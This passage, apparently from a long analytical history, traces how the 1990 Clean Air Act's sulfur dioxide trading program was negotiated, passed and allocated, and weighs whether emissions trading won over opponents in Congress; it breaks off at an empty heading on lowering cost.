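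EDF overstated its case in arguing that trading needed a cap on total emissions to give allowances value. Refiners had traded lead credits under a limit per gallon, which made the credits scarce enough to be worth buying. EDF's better argument was that the lakes needed a cap, because emissions could otherwise rise again as utilities burned more coal or built new plants that the draft did not cover.

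According to Gray, the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, was furious and said a cap "was going to shut the economy down". The worry had some basis, since under a fixed total the owner of a new coal plant would have to get allowances from someone who already had them. But trading was meant to make such transfers possible, and a tight limit on emission rates would also have cost money. The argument was short, as Gray remembered it, and Bush accepted the cap.

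#### Ten million tons

When Bush met with Heinz and 16 other legislators on June 5, the options were to cut SO2 by 8 million tons by 1995 or by 10 million tons by 2000. Heinz's staff noted that the United Mine Workers expected utilities to break about a dozen coal contracts under the smaller cut and 50 under the larger one.

Bush's advisers recommended a cut of 8 million tons, but he chose 10 million. Reilly said that Bush wanted to repair relations with Canada. Others told Smithsonian magazine that the White House was full of sports fans, and that in basketball a player has to score in double digits to count. Environmental groups had been demanding 10 million tons for years, so the larger number made it harder for them to oppose a Republican bill. These explanations could all be true, and none of them depends on how much acid a lake can tolerate. Chan and colleagues describe the choice of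 cap as "somewhat ad hoc".

Stavins later argued in Grist that emissions trading succeeded politically in part because the economists who supported it accepted a target that politicians had chosen, even if it was inefficient, and concentrated on meeting it cheaply. Dales had recommended the same division of labor in 1968.

The 10-million-ton option also gave utilities more time, until 2000, so they could spread out their spending. It was therefore less harsh than a comparison of the tonnages alone would suggest.

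#### Measuring instead of approving

In the spring of 1989 Brian McLean, a career official at the EPA, proposed ending case-by-case approval. Instruments would continuously measure every power plant's emissions, and at the end of the year the EPA would compare each plant's total with the allowances its owner held. Regulators would not have to review how a plant had reduced its emissions or whether a particular trade was a good idea.

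McLean's plan dealt with most of the problems Hahn and Hester had found in the earlier programs. Those programs required a seller to prove a reduction from a baseline, which meant arguing about what the plant would otherwise have emitted. Once the government had handed out the allowances under McLean's plan, the EPA would only need to know actual emissions.

Goffman said the plan would "radically disempower the regulators" and called McLean heroic for championing it. The plan did reduce their power over individual plants, but it also gave them much better information than they had ever had and a simple test that a utility could not easily dispute. One participant in the workshop that Chan and colleagues describe had opposed the monitors because of their cost, but later came to think the program's legitimacy depended on them.

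Bush announced the proposal in the Rose Garden on June 12, 1989, thanking Project 88 by name, and sent the bill to Congress on July 21.

### "A license to pollute"

Some of the fiercest opponents of trading were environmentalists who had wanted an acid rain law for years. Many groups in the Clean Air Coalition, which had lobbied for one, thought trading would let polluters buy their way out of cutting emissions. They debated a motion to censure EDF at the coalition's national meeting. Krupp said EDF had committed two sins, talking to a Republican White House and promoting a heresy. Reilly complained that the coalition called Bush's bill weak even though it contained the 10-million-ton cut the coalition had asked for.

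Utility executives, by contrast, doubted the value of allowances, which Smithsonian magazine calls pieces of paper printed by the government. A plant owner who relied on buying them would be in trouble if nobody sold any, whereas one who installed a scrubber, however expensive, would have a way to cut emissions. The executives expected allowances to cost $500 to $1,000 a ton and the whole program to cost $5 billion to $25 billion a year.

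Opposition to trading itself came mostly from the left. In 1981 the political scientist Steven Kelman surveyed congressional staff about market-based environmental policy. Republicans tended to like it because they liked free markets, while Democrats tended to dislike it for reasons that were just as ideological. According to Stavins, few on either side understood the economic argument. Proposing a market-based policy could therefore lose votes among the people who cared most about acid rain.

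Some environmentalists objected on moral grounds. The chair of the Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, told Heinz at a lunch that tradable permits were immoral because they would create a right to pollute. Hahn and Hester had described two versions of this objection in 1987. Some people held that clean air is a right that nobody may sell at any price. Others worried that if the law let companies weigh clean air against profit, the public might come to see pollution as an ordinary business decision.

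The philosopher Michael Sandel developed the second version in a New York Times article in December 1997, days after negotiators had adopted the Kyoto climate treaty. He based his argument on the difference between a fine and a fee. A community imposes a fine for an act it considers wrong, while a fee is only a price. A rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and gladly pays the fine has still done something wrong, and has made it worse by treating the fine as a fee. Sandel thought that tradable permits turn pollution into something people may do if they pay, and so remove a stigma it deserves. He also feared that rich countries would buy their way out of a sacrifice that all countries ought to share.

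The objection is strong in the case of acid rain. An Ohio utility that buys allowances pays another utility, perhaps one in Florida. People who fish in an Adirondack lake have not agreed to the sale and get none of the money. If a rule required the Ohio plant to clean up and it did not, they could at least say that it was breaking the law.

Heinz replied to the Sierra Club that companies already had the right to pollute, and "now we're going to charge them for it". Wirth added that the political decision was how much pollution to allow and where, since nobody was proposing to allow none. Economists likewise argue that an emission standard also permits some pollution, free of charge. They add that under cap-and-trade, the community expresses its disapproval through the cap, and a company that emits more than its allowances cover still breaks the law and pays a penalty. If trading makes each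 ton cheaper to remove, the community can also set a lower cap for the same money.

Heinz's joke was only partly accurate, because the government would give utilities most of their allowances. Utilities would lose the chance to sell any allowance they used but would not pay the public for it. The reply about standards is harder to rebut. The environmental groups' own 10-million-ton reduction goal would leave power plants emitting roughly 9 million tons a year, so the groups had already accepted that a good deal of sulfur would keep falling. Littering is different, because a park can reasonably aim for no beer cans at all.

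Sandel's remaining claim, about attitudes, is partly a prediction that people who see companies buying allowances will come to care less about pollution. Neither side had evidence on this in 1989. The economists' reply also does little for the fishermen, since a national cap does not guarantee that the plant upwind of their lake will cut its emissions.

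## 1989 and 1990: how the bill passed Congress

John Dingell had blocked every clean air bill since 1981, but on July 27, 1989, he introduced President Bush's bill in the House. It had 146 cosponsors, according to the EPA. John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, introduced it in the Senate a week later. Only one of the bill's seven titles dealt with acid rain. Most of the others covered smog, cars, toxic chemicals, permits and enforcement, so a legislator who disliked the acid rain plan had to weigh it against the rest of the bill.

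### Two very different committees

The makeup of the Senate's Committee on Environment and Public Works favored an acid rain bill. Five of its 16 members came from New England, and only five came from states with the old, dirty plants that would have to cut emissions first. Max Baucus, a Democrat from Montana, ran the subcommittee that worked on the bill. His state mined and burned low-sulfur coal and had lost out under the 1977 scrubber rule.

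In September Baucus introduced a clean air bill that did not address acid rain. His subcommittee added Bush's acid rain title, as Garrett and Winner (1992) show in *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*. The full committee approved the bill 15 to 1 on November 16, 1989.

Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican, insisted that the committee's bill repeal the 1977 requirement that new coal plants remove a percentage of their sulfur, and the repeal made it into the final law. But Congress also barred any new standard that would let a plant emit more than the old one would have. The old standard always required removing some of the sulfur in the coal, so a plant still needed a scrubber. Joskow and Schmalensee call this a "Catch-22". In January 1998, the EPA had still not issued a new standard.

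Only two of the 43 members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee were from New England. More than half came from states with plants that would have to cut emissions first. The acid rain title went to a subcommittee under Philip Sharp, a Democrat from high-emitting Indiana. Sharp had supported modest controls, but he wanted a national electricity tax to help pay for anything stricter. Henry Waxman's subcommittee handled other parts of the bill and took from September 1989 to March 1990 to finish.

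Dingell had blocked earlier bills mainly because of cars. In September 1989 he, Waxman and Norman Lent, the committee's senior Republican, agreed on exhaust standards. That agreement probably did more to get the bill moving than anything in the acid rain title. The full committee approved the bill 42 to 1 on May 17, 1990.

### The veto threat and Mitchell's talks

On January 19, 1990, before the Senate committee's bill reached the floor, Bush wrote to Robert Dole, the Republican leader, threatening to veto it because of its cost. The Senate argued about costs for a week. On February 1 George Mitchell, now majority leader, withdrew the bill and began closed-door talks between senators and administration officials.

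The talks lasted a month. Baucus usually chaired them, and Mitchell took over at key moments. Any senator could attend, and the states with the most at stake in acid rain made sure they were represented. Schmalensee took part for the administration, so the account he wrote with Joskow is partly firsthand.

The negotiators had to bring the cost down to a level Bush would accept, and they announced a deal on March 1. The administration estimated that the Senate bill would cost $20 billion a year, on top of the $33 billion the country was already spending, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990). That estimate covered the whole bill, not just acid rain.

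Some of the concessions were on car exhaust. The committee had wanted two rounds of tighter limits, but the deal delayed the first and made the second conditional, as the League of Conservation Voters complained in *Clean Cars and Clean Fuel* (1990). The League's side lost a floor vote on the issue by 52 to 46.

On acid rain, the negotiators moved both phases of the program a year earlier, which made the cuts in 1995 and 2000 larger than Bush had proposed. They then gave the extra tons back to utilities as emission allowances. Robert Byrd and other senators from high-sulfur coal states secured the tons from 1995 as bonus allowances for utilities that installed scrubbers. The tons from 2000 went to various utilities over the next ten years. The earlier dates therefore did less for the lakes than they seemed to, but they gave the negotiators extra allowances to bargain with.

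### The Byrd Amendment

Letting utilities switch to low-sulfur coal threatened the jobs of miners who produced high-sulfur coal. The EPA thought 15,000 of them could be out of work by 2000. Byrd had stepped down as majority leader, but he chaired the Appropriations Committee, which controls federal spending, and many Democrats had worked with him for years. He proposed a program for miners who lost their jobs because of the bill. It would have paid them part of their former earnings and benefits for three years and offered them retraining.

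The plan would have cost $500 million, according to *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (Los Angeles Times, 1990). That is about $33,000 for each of 15,000 miners, less than a year's pay at the average salary of $36,000. The White House called the plan too expensive and threatened a veto. Mitchell and Dole offered a cheaper alternative modeled on the existing program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The Bangor Daily News reported that it would have covered workers in many industries, with higher benefits in areas of high unemployment and in industries such as coal.

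The Senate rejected Byrd's amendment on March 29 by 50 votes to 49. Democrats voted for it by 38 to 16 and Republicans against it by 34 to 11, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 47*. One Democrat from Louisiana did not vote. Most Democrats therefore sided with Byrd and his state's miners against their own leader. Nearly all the Republicans from coal states in the Midwest and Appalachia also voted for the amendment.

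The margin was one vote, so any senator who changed sides could have changed the result. Joe Biden, a Delaware Democrat, supported the amendment, but he left the floor during the vote to take a call from John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, and then voted no. Biden said afterwards that Sununu had guaranteed a veto if the amendment passed.

Some senators may have wanted that veto. Thad Cochran of Mississippi and James McClure of Idaho, both Republicans, voted for the amendment although neither had any high-sulfur miners to protect. Steve Symms, Idaho's other Republican senator, nearly joined them, but others talked him out of it in the last minute of voting. All three had some of the worst ratings in the Senate from both organized labor and environmentalists, so sympathy for miners is an unlikely motive. Joskow and Schmalensee suspect that the three hoped to force Bush to kill the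 bill. The evidence is indirect, and the vote on the bill five days later only partly fits this explanation. Both Idaho senators voted no, but Cochran voted yes.

Congress did enact some help for workers. Bob Wise, a West Virginia Democrat, added it on the House floor, and the final law authorized $250 million over five years for unemployment benefits and job training. Any worker who lost a job because of the law could apply, not only miners. By May 1995 the government had spent less than $29 million of it.

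### The roll calls of 1990

The Senate debated the compromise for a month and adopted 111 amendments before passing it on April 3. The House took three days in May. Its rules allowed only amendments that were on an agreed list or that Dingell, Lent, Waxman and Edward Madigan, an Illinois Republican, accepted. In a statement published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), Bush called the House bill "similar in approach, structure, and content" to his own.

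Since the two chambers had passed different bills, a conference committee had to write a single text for both to vote on again. That makes four votes on passage:

| Date in 1990 | Chamber | Text | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3 | Senate | Senate bill | 89–11 |
| May 23 | House | House bill | 401–21 |
| October 26 | House | Conference report | 401–25 |
| October 27 | Senate | Conference report | 89–10 |

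Accounts of the law often confuse the first pair of votes with the second, which is easy to do because each chamber had the same number of yes votes both times. The second pair, in October, sent the bill to Bush.

In April, Senate Democrats voted for the bill by 50 to 5 and Republicans by 39 to 6, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55*. All five Democratic opponents came from states with a lot of high-sulfur coal. Two were from West Virginia, including Byrd, two from Illinois and one from Ohio. Of the six Republican opponents, two were from Idaho and one each from Wyoming, Utah, Oklahoma and North Carolina. Idaho had no fossil-fueled power plants, so its senators were not protecting local utilities from the acid rain title.

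The House majorities must also have included most members of both parties. The House had about 175 Republicans in 1990, so even if all 25 no votes in October had come from Republicans, about six in seven Republicans would not have opposed the bill.

The conference committee met from July to October. The House prevailed on most of the bill, but the acid rain title came mainly from the Senate. The negotiators made 12 changes to that title that they called technical, and some of these gave particular utilities more allowances. They explained the 328-page law in a 15-page report, so members of Congress put their own interpretations into the Congressional Record, some after the final vote. Garrett and Winner note that colleagues accused some members of trying to win back what they had lost in conference.

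Bush signed the law on November 15, 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that environmentalists and much of the business community supported the bill.

### How the program worked

Title IV of the law created the Acid Rain Program. Phase I, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 261 dirtiest large generating units, at 110 power plants. It required them to cut their combined emissions by about 3.5 million tons a year, and a utility could not comply by shifting generation to uncovered plants. Phase II began in 2000 and covered nearly every fossil-fueled power plant in the 48 contiguous states. Its permanent cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Bonus allowances raised the total to about 9.4 million a year until 2009.

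Utilities got almost all their allowances free. People expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year once the program was fully running, so this was a large gift, although it came with an expensive duty to cut emissions. An allowance was an entry in an EPA computer system, much like money in a checking account. Anyone could own allowances, including brokers who hoped the price would rise and environmental groups that planned never to use them.

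Congress did not make allowances a full property right, so it can reduce their number or abolish them without compensating their owners. The EPA nevertheless issued allowances for years beyond 2010 to give utilities some confidence.

A March 1990 floor amendment from Bob Kasten, a Wisconsin Republican, let utilities bank Phase I allowances for use in Phase II, when the limits would be tighter. This gave them a reason to cut emissions early.

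Enforcement followed Brian McLean's plan for continuous emissions monitoring. Owners had 30 days after the end of each year to turn in their allowances. The penalty for a shortfall was $2,000 a ton, and the owner also had to make up the missing tons with later cuts. According to Chan and colleagues, Congress had never written such penalties into the statute. They applied automatically, so the EPA did not have to decide whether to punish a utility. Even at the highest allowance price utility executives expected, breaking the rule would have cost twice as much as buying allowances.

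#### A small auction

Bush's original proposal did not include a government auction. Congress added one because independent power producers and utilities in fast-growing states, which would need allowances for new plants, feared that established utilities would hoard theirs. Each year the EPA held back about 2.8 percent of each unit's allowances, auctioned them and returned the money to the units' owners. It also had to offer 25,000 allowances a year at a fixed price of $1,500 each, in case no market developed.

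*Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* (Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey, 1996) describes a dispute over what winning bidders should pay. House staff, who represented Midwestern states likely to have allowances to sell, wanted each winner to pay its own bid and were sure this would raise more money for the sellers. Senate staff and the administration wanted every winner to pay the same price.

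That is far from certain. Suppose an allowance is worth $400 to a utility. If everyone pays the same market price, the utility can safely bid $400, because it will probably pay less. If it has to pay its own bid, it will bid lower and try to guess the smallest amount that will win. Schmalensee spent hours trying to explain this to the House staff, who accused him of not understanding basic economics. The House version won, but the administration did not consider it a major issue because it expected utilities to do most of their trading privately.

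### Phase I: a formula and some favors

The Phase I formula gave each unit enough allowances to emit 2.5 pounds of SO2 for every million Btu (mmBtu) of fuel it had burned in an average year from 1985 to 1987:

Allowances = 2.5 × baseline fuel in mmBtu ÷ 2,000

Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons, so a unit with a baseline of 20 million mmBtu received 2.5 × 20,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 25,000 allowances a year. If that unit had been emitting 4 pounds per mmBtu, or 40,000 tons a year, its owner had to cut emissions by 15,000 tons, buy 15,000 allowances or do some of each.

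The formula accounts for about 96 percent of the 5.7 million allowances that Phase I units received each year, not counting the scrubber bonuses. Most of the small departures seem to come from differences in the data, but others are harder to defend. Before the Senate voted, its negotiators added eight units to the list. Two of them, in Wisconsin, had shut down in 1988, but their owners still received allowances.

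Late in the conference, legislators gave another 200,000 allowances a year to units in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. Sharp represented Indiana, and Madigan was the senior Republican on Waxman's subcommittee. The extra allowances were partly a substitute for the national electricity tax that the Midwest had wanted. Congress added them to the total instead of taking them from other states, so the favor allowed up to a million more tons of SO2 over five years.

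Congress set aside a larger pool of bonus allowances, 3.5 million in total or an average of 700,000 a year, for utilities that used scrubbers instead of switching to cleaner coal. Units in Ohio received about 167,000 of them a year, and those in Tennessee, Indiana and West Virginia about 100,000 each. The bonuses helped miners of dirtier coal keep their customers, but they also rewarded utilities for choosing a particular way to cut emissions.

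### Phase II: thirty rules and a ratchet

The basic Phase II rule set a unit's allowances by multiplying its baseline fuel use by either its actual 1985 emission rate or 1.2 pounds per mmBtu, the 1971 limit for new coal plants, whichever was lower. Congress chose 1985 because NAPAP, the federal research program on acid rain, had compiled unusually good emissions data for that year, and those data helped determine who got billions of dollars' worth of allowances.

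The final law has about 30 provisions on Phase II allowances, spread over eight dense pages. Some deal with real problems, such as a unit that had broken down during the baseline years and so had burned unusually little fuel. Others describe a single beneficiary without naming it:

- States with more than 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity whose population had grown by over 25 percent from 1980 to 1988 got extra allowances. Only Florida qualified.
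- A bonus for a utility that supplied electricity, steam and natural gas to a city and one neighboring county went to Consolidated Edison in New York.
- One provision covered certain small units built before 1966 in a system with fewer than 78,000 customers. It fit two units in Springfield, Missouri.
- Large units burning lignite, a low-grade coal, got better terms if their whole state met federal air standards. The units were in North Dakota, the home state of Quentin Burdick, who chaired the Senate's environment committee.

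Bob Graham, a Democrat, had secured the first of these for Florida. Republican leaders then insisted on another provision for the state so that its Republican senator, Connie Mack, could claim some credit too. Ten Midwestern states shared 50,000 bonus allowances a year, and states with clean power plants, on the opposite side of the dispute, could draw on a bonus pool of 125,000.

The many favors would have pushed the total number of allowances well over the cap. The Senate's negotiators had expected this and added a provision known as the ratchet, which required the EPA to apply all the other rules first and then cut nearly everyone's allowances by the same percentage to fit the cap. When the agency did the calculation in 1992, the other rules gave out 9.88 million basic allowances and the limit was 8.90 million, so the ratchet cut those allowances by about a tenth. Most of the people involved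 had expected to lose less than 5 percent.

The ratchet protected the cap, but it also made each favor easy to grant. If one utility got an extra 10,000 allowances, every other owner lost only about a tenth of one percent. No one had much reason to fight over that, but the losses added up. Under the basic rule alone, the total would have come in below the cap, and every unit could have had 8.5 percent more. For the unit in the Phase I example, the arithmetic looks like this:

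| Phase II rule | Allowances a year |
|---|---|
| Basic rule (1.2 × 20,000,000 ÷ 2,000) | 12,000 |
| Basic rule, scaled up to the cap | about 13,000 |
| Actual law, after the ratchet, with no special favors | about 10,800 |

Other utilities' exceptions therefore cost this unit's owner about 2,200 allowances a year.

### Which states gained and lost

The Senate and House never held a recorded vote on how to divide the allowances. To find out who had won, Joskow and Schmalensee calculated what each state would have received in Phase II under three alternatives. These were the basic rule, a version with the law's more technical adjustments, and the division that would have cost least if states could not trade with one another. They compared the average of the three with what each state actually got:

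| Largest gains | Allowances a year | Largest losses | Allowances a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | +61,700 (202%) | West Virginia | −93,700 (18%) |
| New York | +59,000 (28%) | Pennsylvania | −88,100 (14%) |
| Illinois | +57,100 (15%) | Tennessee | −50,100 (16%) |
| Louisiana | +29,800 (34%) | Kentucky | −31,400 (8%) |
| Florida | +27,500 (6%) | Virginia | −25,800 (17%) |

Congress was less generous to the states with the most to lose, except in Illinois and a few other places. The large, very dirty units got 2.4 million allowances a year, instead of the 2.9 million they would have received under the basic rule. The cleanest units received more than twice as many allowances as they had tons of emissions. Their owners argued that they had already cleaned up and deserved better treatment. Western senators may also have wanted to retaliate against the Midwest for the scrubber rule of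 1977.

Joskow and Schmalensee then used regressions to test which state characteristics were associated with gains or losses. They measured how dirty a state was in several ways, such as by its emission rate and its number of high-sulfur coal miners. Their measures of political clout were whether it was a large swing state in the 1988 presidential election, whether it was a large state with a close race for governor in 1990, and how many senior posts it held on Dingell's committee and the two subcommittees. In all 12 regressions, each using one measure of dirtiness and one of clout, dirtier states did worse and states with more clout did better, and all 24 estimates were statistically significant.

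The dirtiness measures are so closely related to one another that the regressions cannot show which of them mattered, and the same is true of the measures of clout. The 12 regressions explained between 18 and 40 percent of the variation among states. In the regression that explained the most, each senior House post was associated with about 30,000 extra allowances a year, but only five states held such posts. California, New York and Illinois gained a lot, while Michigan and Indiana, the home states of Dingell and Sharp, each lost about 15,000. It is also unclear whether the posts produced the gains, since California's chairman, Waxman, was mainly concerned with other parts of the bill.

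The dirty states may have accepted fewer Phase II allowances in return for things they wanted more. Ohio and Indiana did well in Phase I, when their utilities faced the first large costs. West Virginia, Pennsylvania and Kentucky seem to have concentrated on scrubber bonuses and help for miners. When Joskow and Schmalensee ran the same regressions for the 21 states in Phase I, dirtier states tended to do better, but most of the estimates were too uncertain to show much. Georgia was an exception. It lost in both phases, although it had some of the highest emissions in the country and no coal miners to protect.

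Dingell and Byrd had been able to stop acid rain bills, but neither could get his state a good share of the Phase II allowances once a bill was moving through Congress. Byrd's state lost more than any other.

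## Whether the market instrument won over opponents in 1990

Acid rain bills failed throughout the 1980s. Then a bill with emissions trading passed the Senate by nine to one and the House by sixteen to one, so it is natural to think that trading made the difference. As a full argument, the claim goes like this:

1. Opponents of acid rain controls had ideological objections.
2. They objected to command-and-control rules in particular.
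3. Trading let companies choose how to cut emissions, which removed the objection.
4. The opponents therefore came around, and the bill passed.

The claim that the market instrument won over opponents is about why Congress acted on acid rain at all. Much of what participants have written addresses only the separate question of why Congress chose trading as the method.

### A dispute between regions

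Most opponents wanted to protect their region's coal mines and keep its electricity bills down. According to Chan and colleagues, power industry politics divided more by region than by party or ideology. One participant in their workshop recalled that members of the House subcommittee on acid rain did not automatically object to environmental regulation. They worried about higher electricity rates in their districts and were open to cutting SO2 if their constituents got a fair deal. Joskow and Schmalensee saw so little sign of a party split that they left party and ideology out of their regressions on the allowances, so those regressions could not show whether ideology had an effect.

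The argument that trading won over opponents fits badly with what happened to the three men who had blocked earlier bills. Reagan left office. Byrd gave up the Senate leadership and voted against the bill in April 1990, even though it included trading. Dingell was mainly concerned about cars, and he settled that issue with Waxman in a separate agreement on exhaust standards.

Some opponents do look ideological, most clearly Idaho's two senators, McClure and Symms. The acid rain title cost their state's utilities nothing, and environmentalists rated both men poorly. If emissions trading could win over people who disliked regulation on principle, it should have worked on them, but both voted no. They may have been objecting to other parts of the bill, but even then trading was not enough to change their votes.

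### Kelman's survey

The best evidence that ideology mattered comes from Steven Kelman's survey of congressional staff, published in 1981, which asked about charging companies for their pollution. This was one of the alternatives economists favored most. Kelman (1981) observed in *Economists and the environmental muddle* that economists had spent a decade telling the government, almost unanimously, that it was cleaning up the environment in the wrong way.

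Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) report in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* that Republicans who liked pollution charges gave reasons such as "the free market works", and that Democrats' objections were just as ideological. Kelman found that environmentalists also answered in ideological terms. Industry was hostile to charges too, so opinion did not divide simply between left and right.

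The survey makes it plausible that a market design appealed to Republicans in 1989. Bush had called for looking "to the marketplace for innovative solutions" to environmental problems, and Chan and colleagues are not surprised that a president with his views and campaign promise chose a market. The Reagan administration had just deregulated several industries, and the collapse of the Soviet Union was making central planning look even worse.

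But the survey supports only part of the argument. Kelman asked about charges, which make a company pay for every ton it emits, while the 1990 law gave companies most of their allowances free. He also asked about methods of regulation in general, so the answers do not show why anyone opposed acid rain bills. And if views of market instruments followed ideology, trading should have lost Democratic votes as well as gained Republican ones. Democrats had large majorities in both chambers, so on Kelman's evidence alone trading looks like a poor way to build support, and something else must have kept Democrats behind the bill.

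### Winning over the left

Chan and colleagues name environmental groups and Democrats as the main opponents of market-based policy at the time. Keohane and colleagues describe two practical worries besides the moral objection to a "license to pollute". If permits became private property, the government might have to compensate their owners before tightening the limits, a problem the 1990 law avoided. Trading could also create hot spots, where pollution stays high because nearby plants buy permits instead of cutting emissions.

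Trading also created new opponents. The United Mine Workers fought it because it would encourage utilities to switch from unionized eastern mines to largely non-union ones in Wyoming. Utility executives doubted that anyone would sell them allowances, even though a market was supposed to please them.

The White House had to persuade people to accept emissions trading. It hoped that support from the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) would protect the plan from opposition by other environmental groups. Several former Bush officials told Chan and colleagues that trading could not have won support in Congress without EDF. They may have given an old ally too much credit, since EDF's president, Krupp, was at the same workshop, but the White House did need someone whom environmentalists trusted.

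Keohane and colleagues point out that supporting trading set EDF apart from its competitors for members and donations. EDF also had a good environmental argument, that a cheaper method would make a larger cut politically possible. The cut of 10 million tons matched what environmental groups had demanded for years, and it probably did at least as much to persuade the left to accept trading as trading did to persuade the right to accept the cut.

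### Conventional rules in the same bill

If opponents objected to command-and-control regulation, they should have objected to most of the 1990 law. It required the EPA to write a technology standard for each of 189 toxic air pollutants, set at the greatest reduction achievable once costs were taken into account. The EPA had issued only seven standards for such pollutants since 1970, according to Schmalensee and Stavins in *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act*, so the new requirement greatly expanded conventional regulation. The law also set new rules for motor fuels and car exhaust. Apart from acid rain, it used trading mainly to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

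Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report that 87 percent of Republicans in both chambers voted for the 1990 package. Those supporters cannot all have firmly objected to command-and-control.

A defender of the argument could reply that trading made the rest of the package acceptable. The roll calls cannot rule this out, because members had to vote on the whole bill at once and never voted separately on trading or the allocation of allowances. Keohane and colleagues note that it is virtually impossible to tell from votes on such omnibus bills what a legislator thought of any one part. But measures on smog, car exhaust and toxic chemicals had been stuck in Congress for most of the same decade, and Congress passed these parts of the bill with mostly conventional rules. Trading might have helped them indirectly by ending the fight over acid rain, but that does not explain why Dingell gave way on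 cars.

The 1970 vote on the original Clean Air Act also counts against the argument. All the federal rules under that act were technology or performance standards, yet only one member of Congress voted no, so a clean air law could win near-unanimous support without a market instrument.

The comparison with 1970 is limited because legislators did not yet know what the rules would cost. Almost no one opposed command-and-control then, but opposition could have developed later, and 109 House members voted against amendments to the act in 1977. The Republican votes for conventional rules in 1990 are therefore better evidence than the 1970 vote.

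### Stavins's reasons for choosing trading

Stavins, writing in Grist, gave seven reasons why Congress adopted the SO2 market:

- Pollution control had become expensive. By 1990 it cost the country $125 billion a year, nearly four times as much as in 1972 after adjusting for inflation.
- EDF supported trading strongly and publicly.
- Trading came with a large cut in emissions, where it might only have moved existing cuts from one source to another.
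- Economists accepted the target that politicians had chosen and concentrated on how to meet it cheaply.
- Acid rain was not yet regulated, so no one had a stake in keeping an existing program.
- The political center had moved toward markets during 15 years of debate over deregulating airlines, trucking, railroads, telecommunications and banking.
- By chance, the right people held key positions in the White House, the EPA, Congress and environmental groups.

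Stavins was close to these events as the director of Project 88, and the list is a good account of why trading became the method, but a less complete one of why Congress acted. Expensive regulation, for instance, is a reason to want a cheaper method, but also a reason to oppose any new law.

The claim that acid rain was unregulated is also too broad. Federal rules had covered sulfur since 1970, and high-sulfur coal miners had a large stake in the scrubber requirement for new plants. In 1990 the miners had enough influence to get bonus allowances for utilities that installed scrubbers. Stavins's point holds better for old plants, since the 1990 program did not replace an earlier federal acid rain program.

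No crisis forced Congress to pass the 1990 law. Chan and colleagues contrast it with most earlier landmark environmental laws, which followed one, and suggest that the absence of a crisis may have left policymakers freer to try a flexible approach. Some workshop participants remembered more pressure than this implies, because the summer of 1988 brought unusual heat, heavy smog and reports of ocean pollution off New York and New Jersey. But others said the acid rain program itself got little attention from the public or environmental groups, partly because people had been arguing about acid rain for more than ten years.

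### What changed after 1988

A change of leaders shortly beforehand helps explain why a bill passed in 1990 after a decade of failures. Within a few months, Bush replaced Reagan as president and Mitchell replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. Reagan and Byrd, two of the three main opponents, had used those positions to block bills, while both successors wanted a law. Mitchell also needed Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, which gave him a reason to bargain with Bush.

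Public concern about the environment rose gradually over the 1980s, when the Sierra Club's membership grew more than sixfold. That concern probably had its effect mainly through political leaders, since Bush made his promise while trying to win suburban voters.

The loss of eastern mining jobs weakened the opposition but did not end it, since the Byrd Amendment still came within one vote of passing.

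Less polarized parties can help explain why the majorities were so large, but not why the law passed in 1990 rather than earlier. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) describe moderates disappearing from Congress gradually over decades, so the parties were probably no further apart in 1984, when the House acid rain bill died in a subcommittee, than in 1990.

New leaders seem to be the most important of these causes. Trading arrived at almost the same time, so the dates alone don't show which mattered more. The progress of the bill's other parts suggests that the new leaders did, because the change in leadership explains it more easily than trading does.

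### Votes that Congress never held

Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes on how to divide the Phase II allowances, assuming that all legislators would support whichever division gave their own state more. One version counted every difference, while another counted only differences of at least 5 percent. The second version assumed that legislators from states with smaller differences would split evenly, so its totals leave them out.

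The table lists yes votes first. Under equal percentage cuts, every state would receive allowances in proportion to its past emissions. The basic rule is the 1.2-pound formula, and the adjusted rule adds the law's more technical provisions. The least-cost division is the cheapest if states cannot trade with each other.

| Proposed change | Senate, any difference | House, any difference | Senate, 5% or more | House, 5% or more |
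|---|---|---|---|---|
| From equal percentage cuts to the basic rule | 70–24 | 303–126 | 68–20 | 302–102 |
| From the basic rule to the final law | 50–44 | 209–220 | 40–24 | 170–113 |
| From the adjusted rule to the final law | 42–52 | 207–222 | 28–28 | 138–106 |
| From the least-cost division to the final law | 48–46 | 242–187 | 40–40 | 197–168 |

If every allowance mattered, the final law would have lost to the adjusted rule in both chambers and to the basic rule in the House. If small differences did not matter, using a 5 percent threshold, it would have at least tied every time. Using the threshold seems more realistic, because legislators would have had trouble working out small differences between such complicated rules during a debate.

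The results also fit what happened on the Senate floor. It is hard to stop a determined group of senators from offering an amendment, so if another division had been clearly more popular, someone would probably have forced a vote on it.

The final division still could not have beaten every alternative, since no division can. Suppose three states have 10 allowances each. The first two can outvote the third and change the split to 12, 12 and 6. The third can then offer the first a split of 13, 4 and 13, and those two will outvote the second. The simulation also ignores other deals. Every state except North Dakota would have gained from removing the special terms for North Dakota's power plants, but they would have gained little and would have angered Burdick, who chaired the Senate's environment committee.

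The most lopsided result is the preference for the basic rule over equal percentage cuts. Most states were fairly clean and did better when a few dirty states made most of the cuts. Many bills of the 1980s had taken this approach, and Joskow and Schmalensee think powerful legislators from the dirty states blocked them. The result supports the view that new leaders mattered, because it suggests a potential majority already existed. But the evidence is weaker than the wide margins suggest, because a legislator who wants other states to make the cuts may still prefer no cuts at all.

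The simulation cannot show whether trading won any votes, because all of its options are ways to divide allowances and none is a command-and-control bill. The simulated legislators also care only about their own states. The results show that regional self-interest alone could have produced the final allocation, but not that real legislators had no ideological motives.

### Four ways trading could have helped

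A policy instrument can help a bill pass by lowering its cost, compensating the losers, giving a party a reason to support it, or changing what people believe about the problem. The evidence from 1990 is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

#### Lowering the cost

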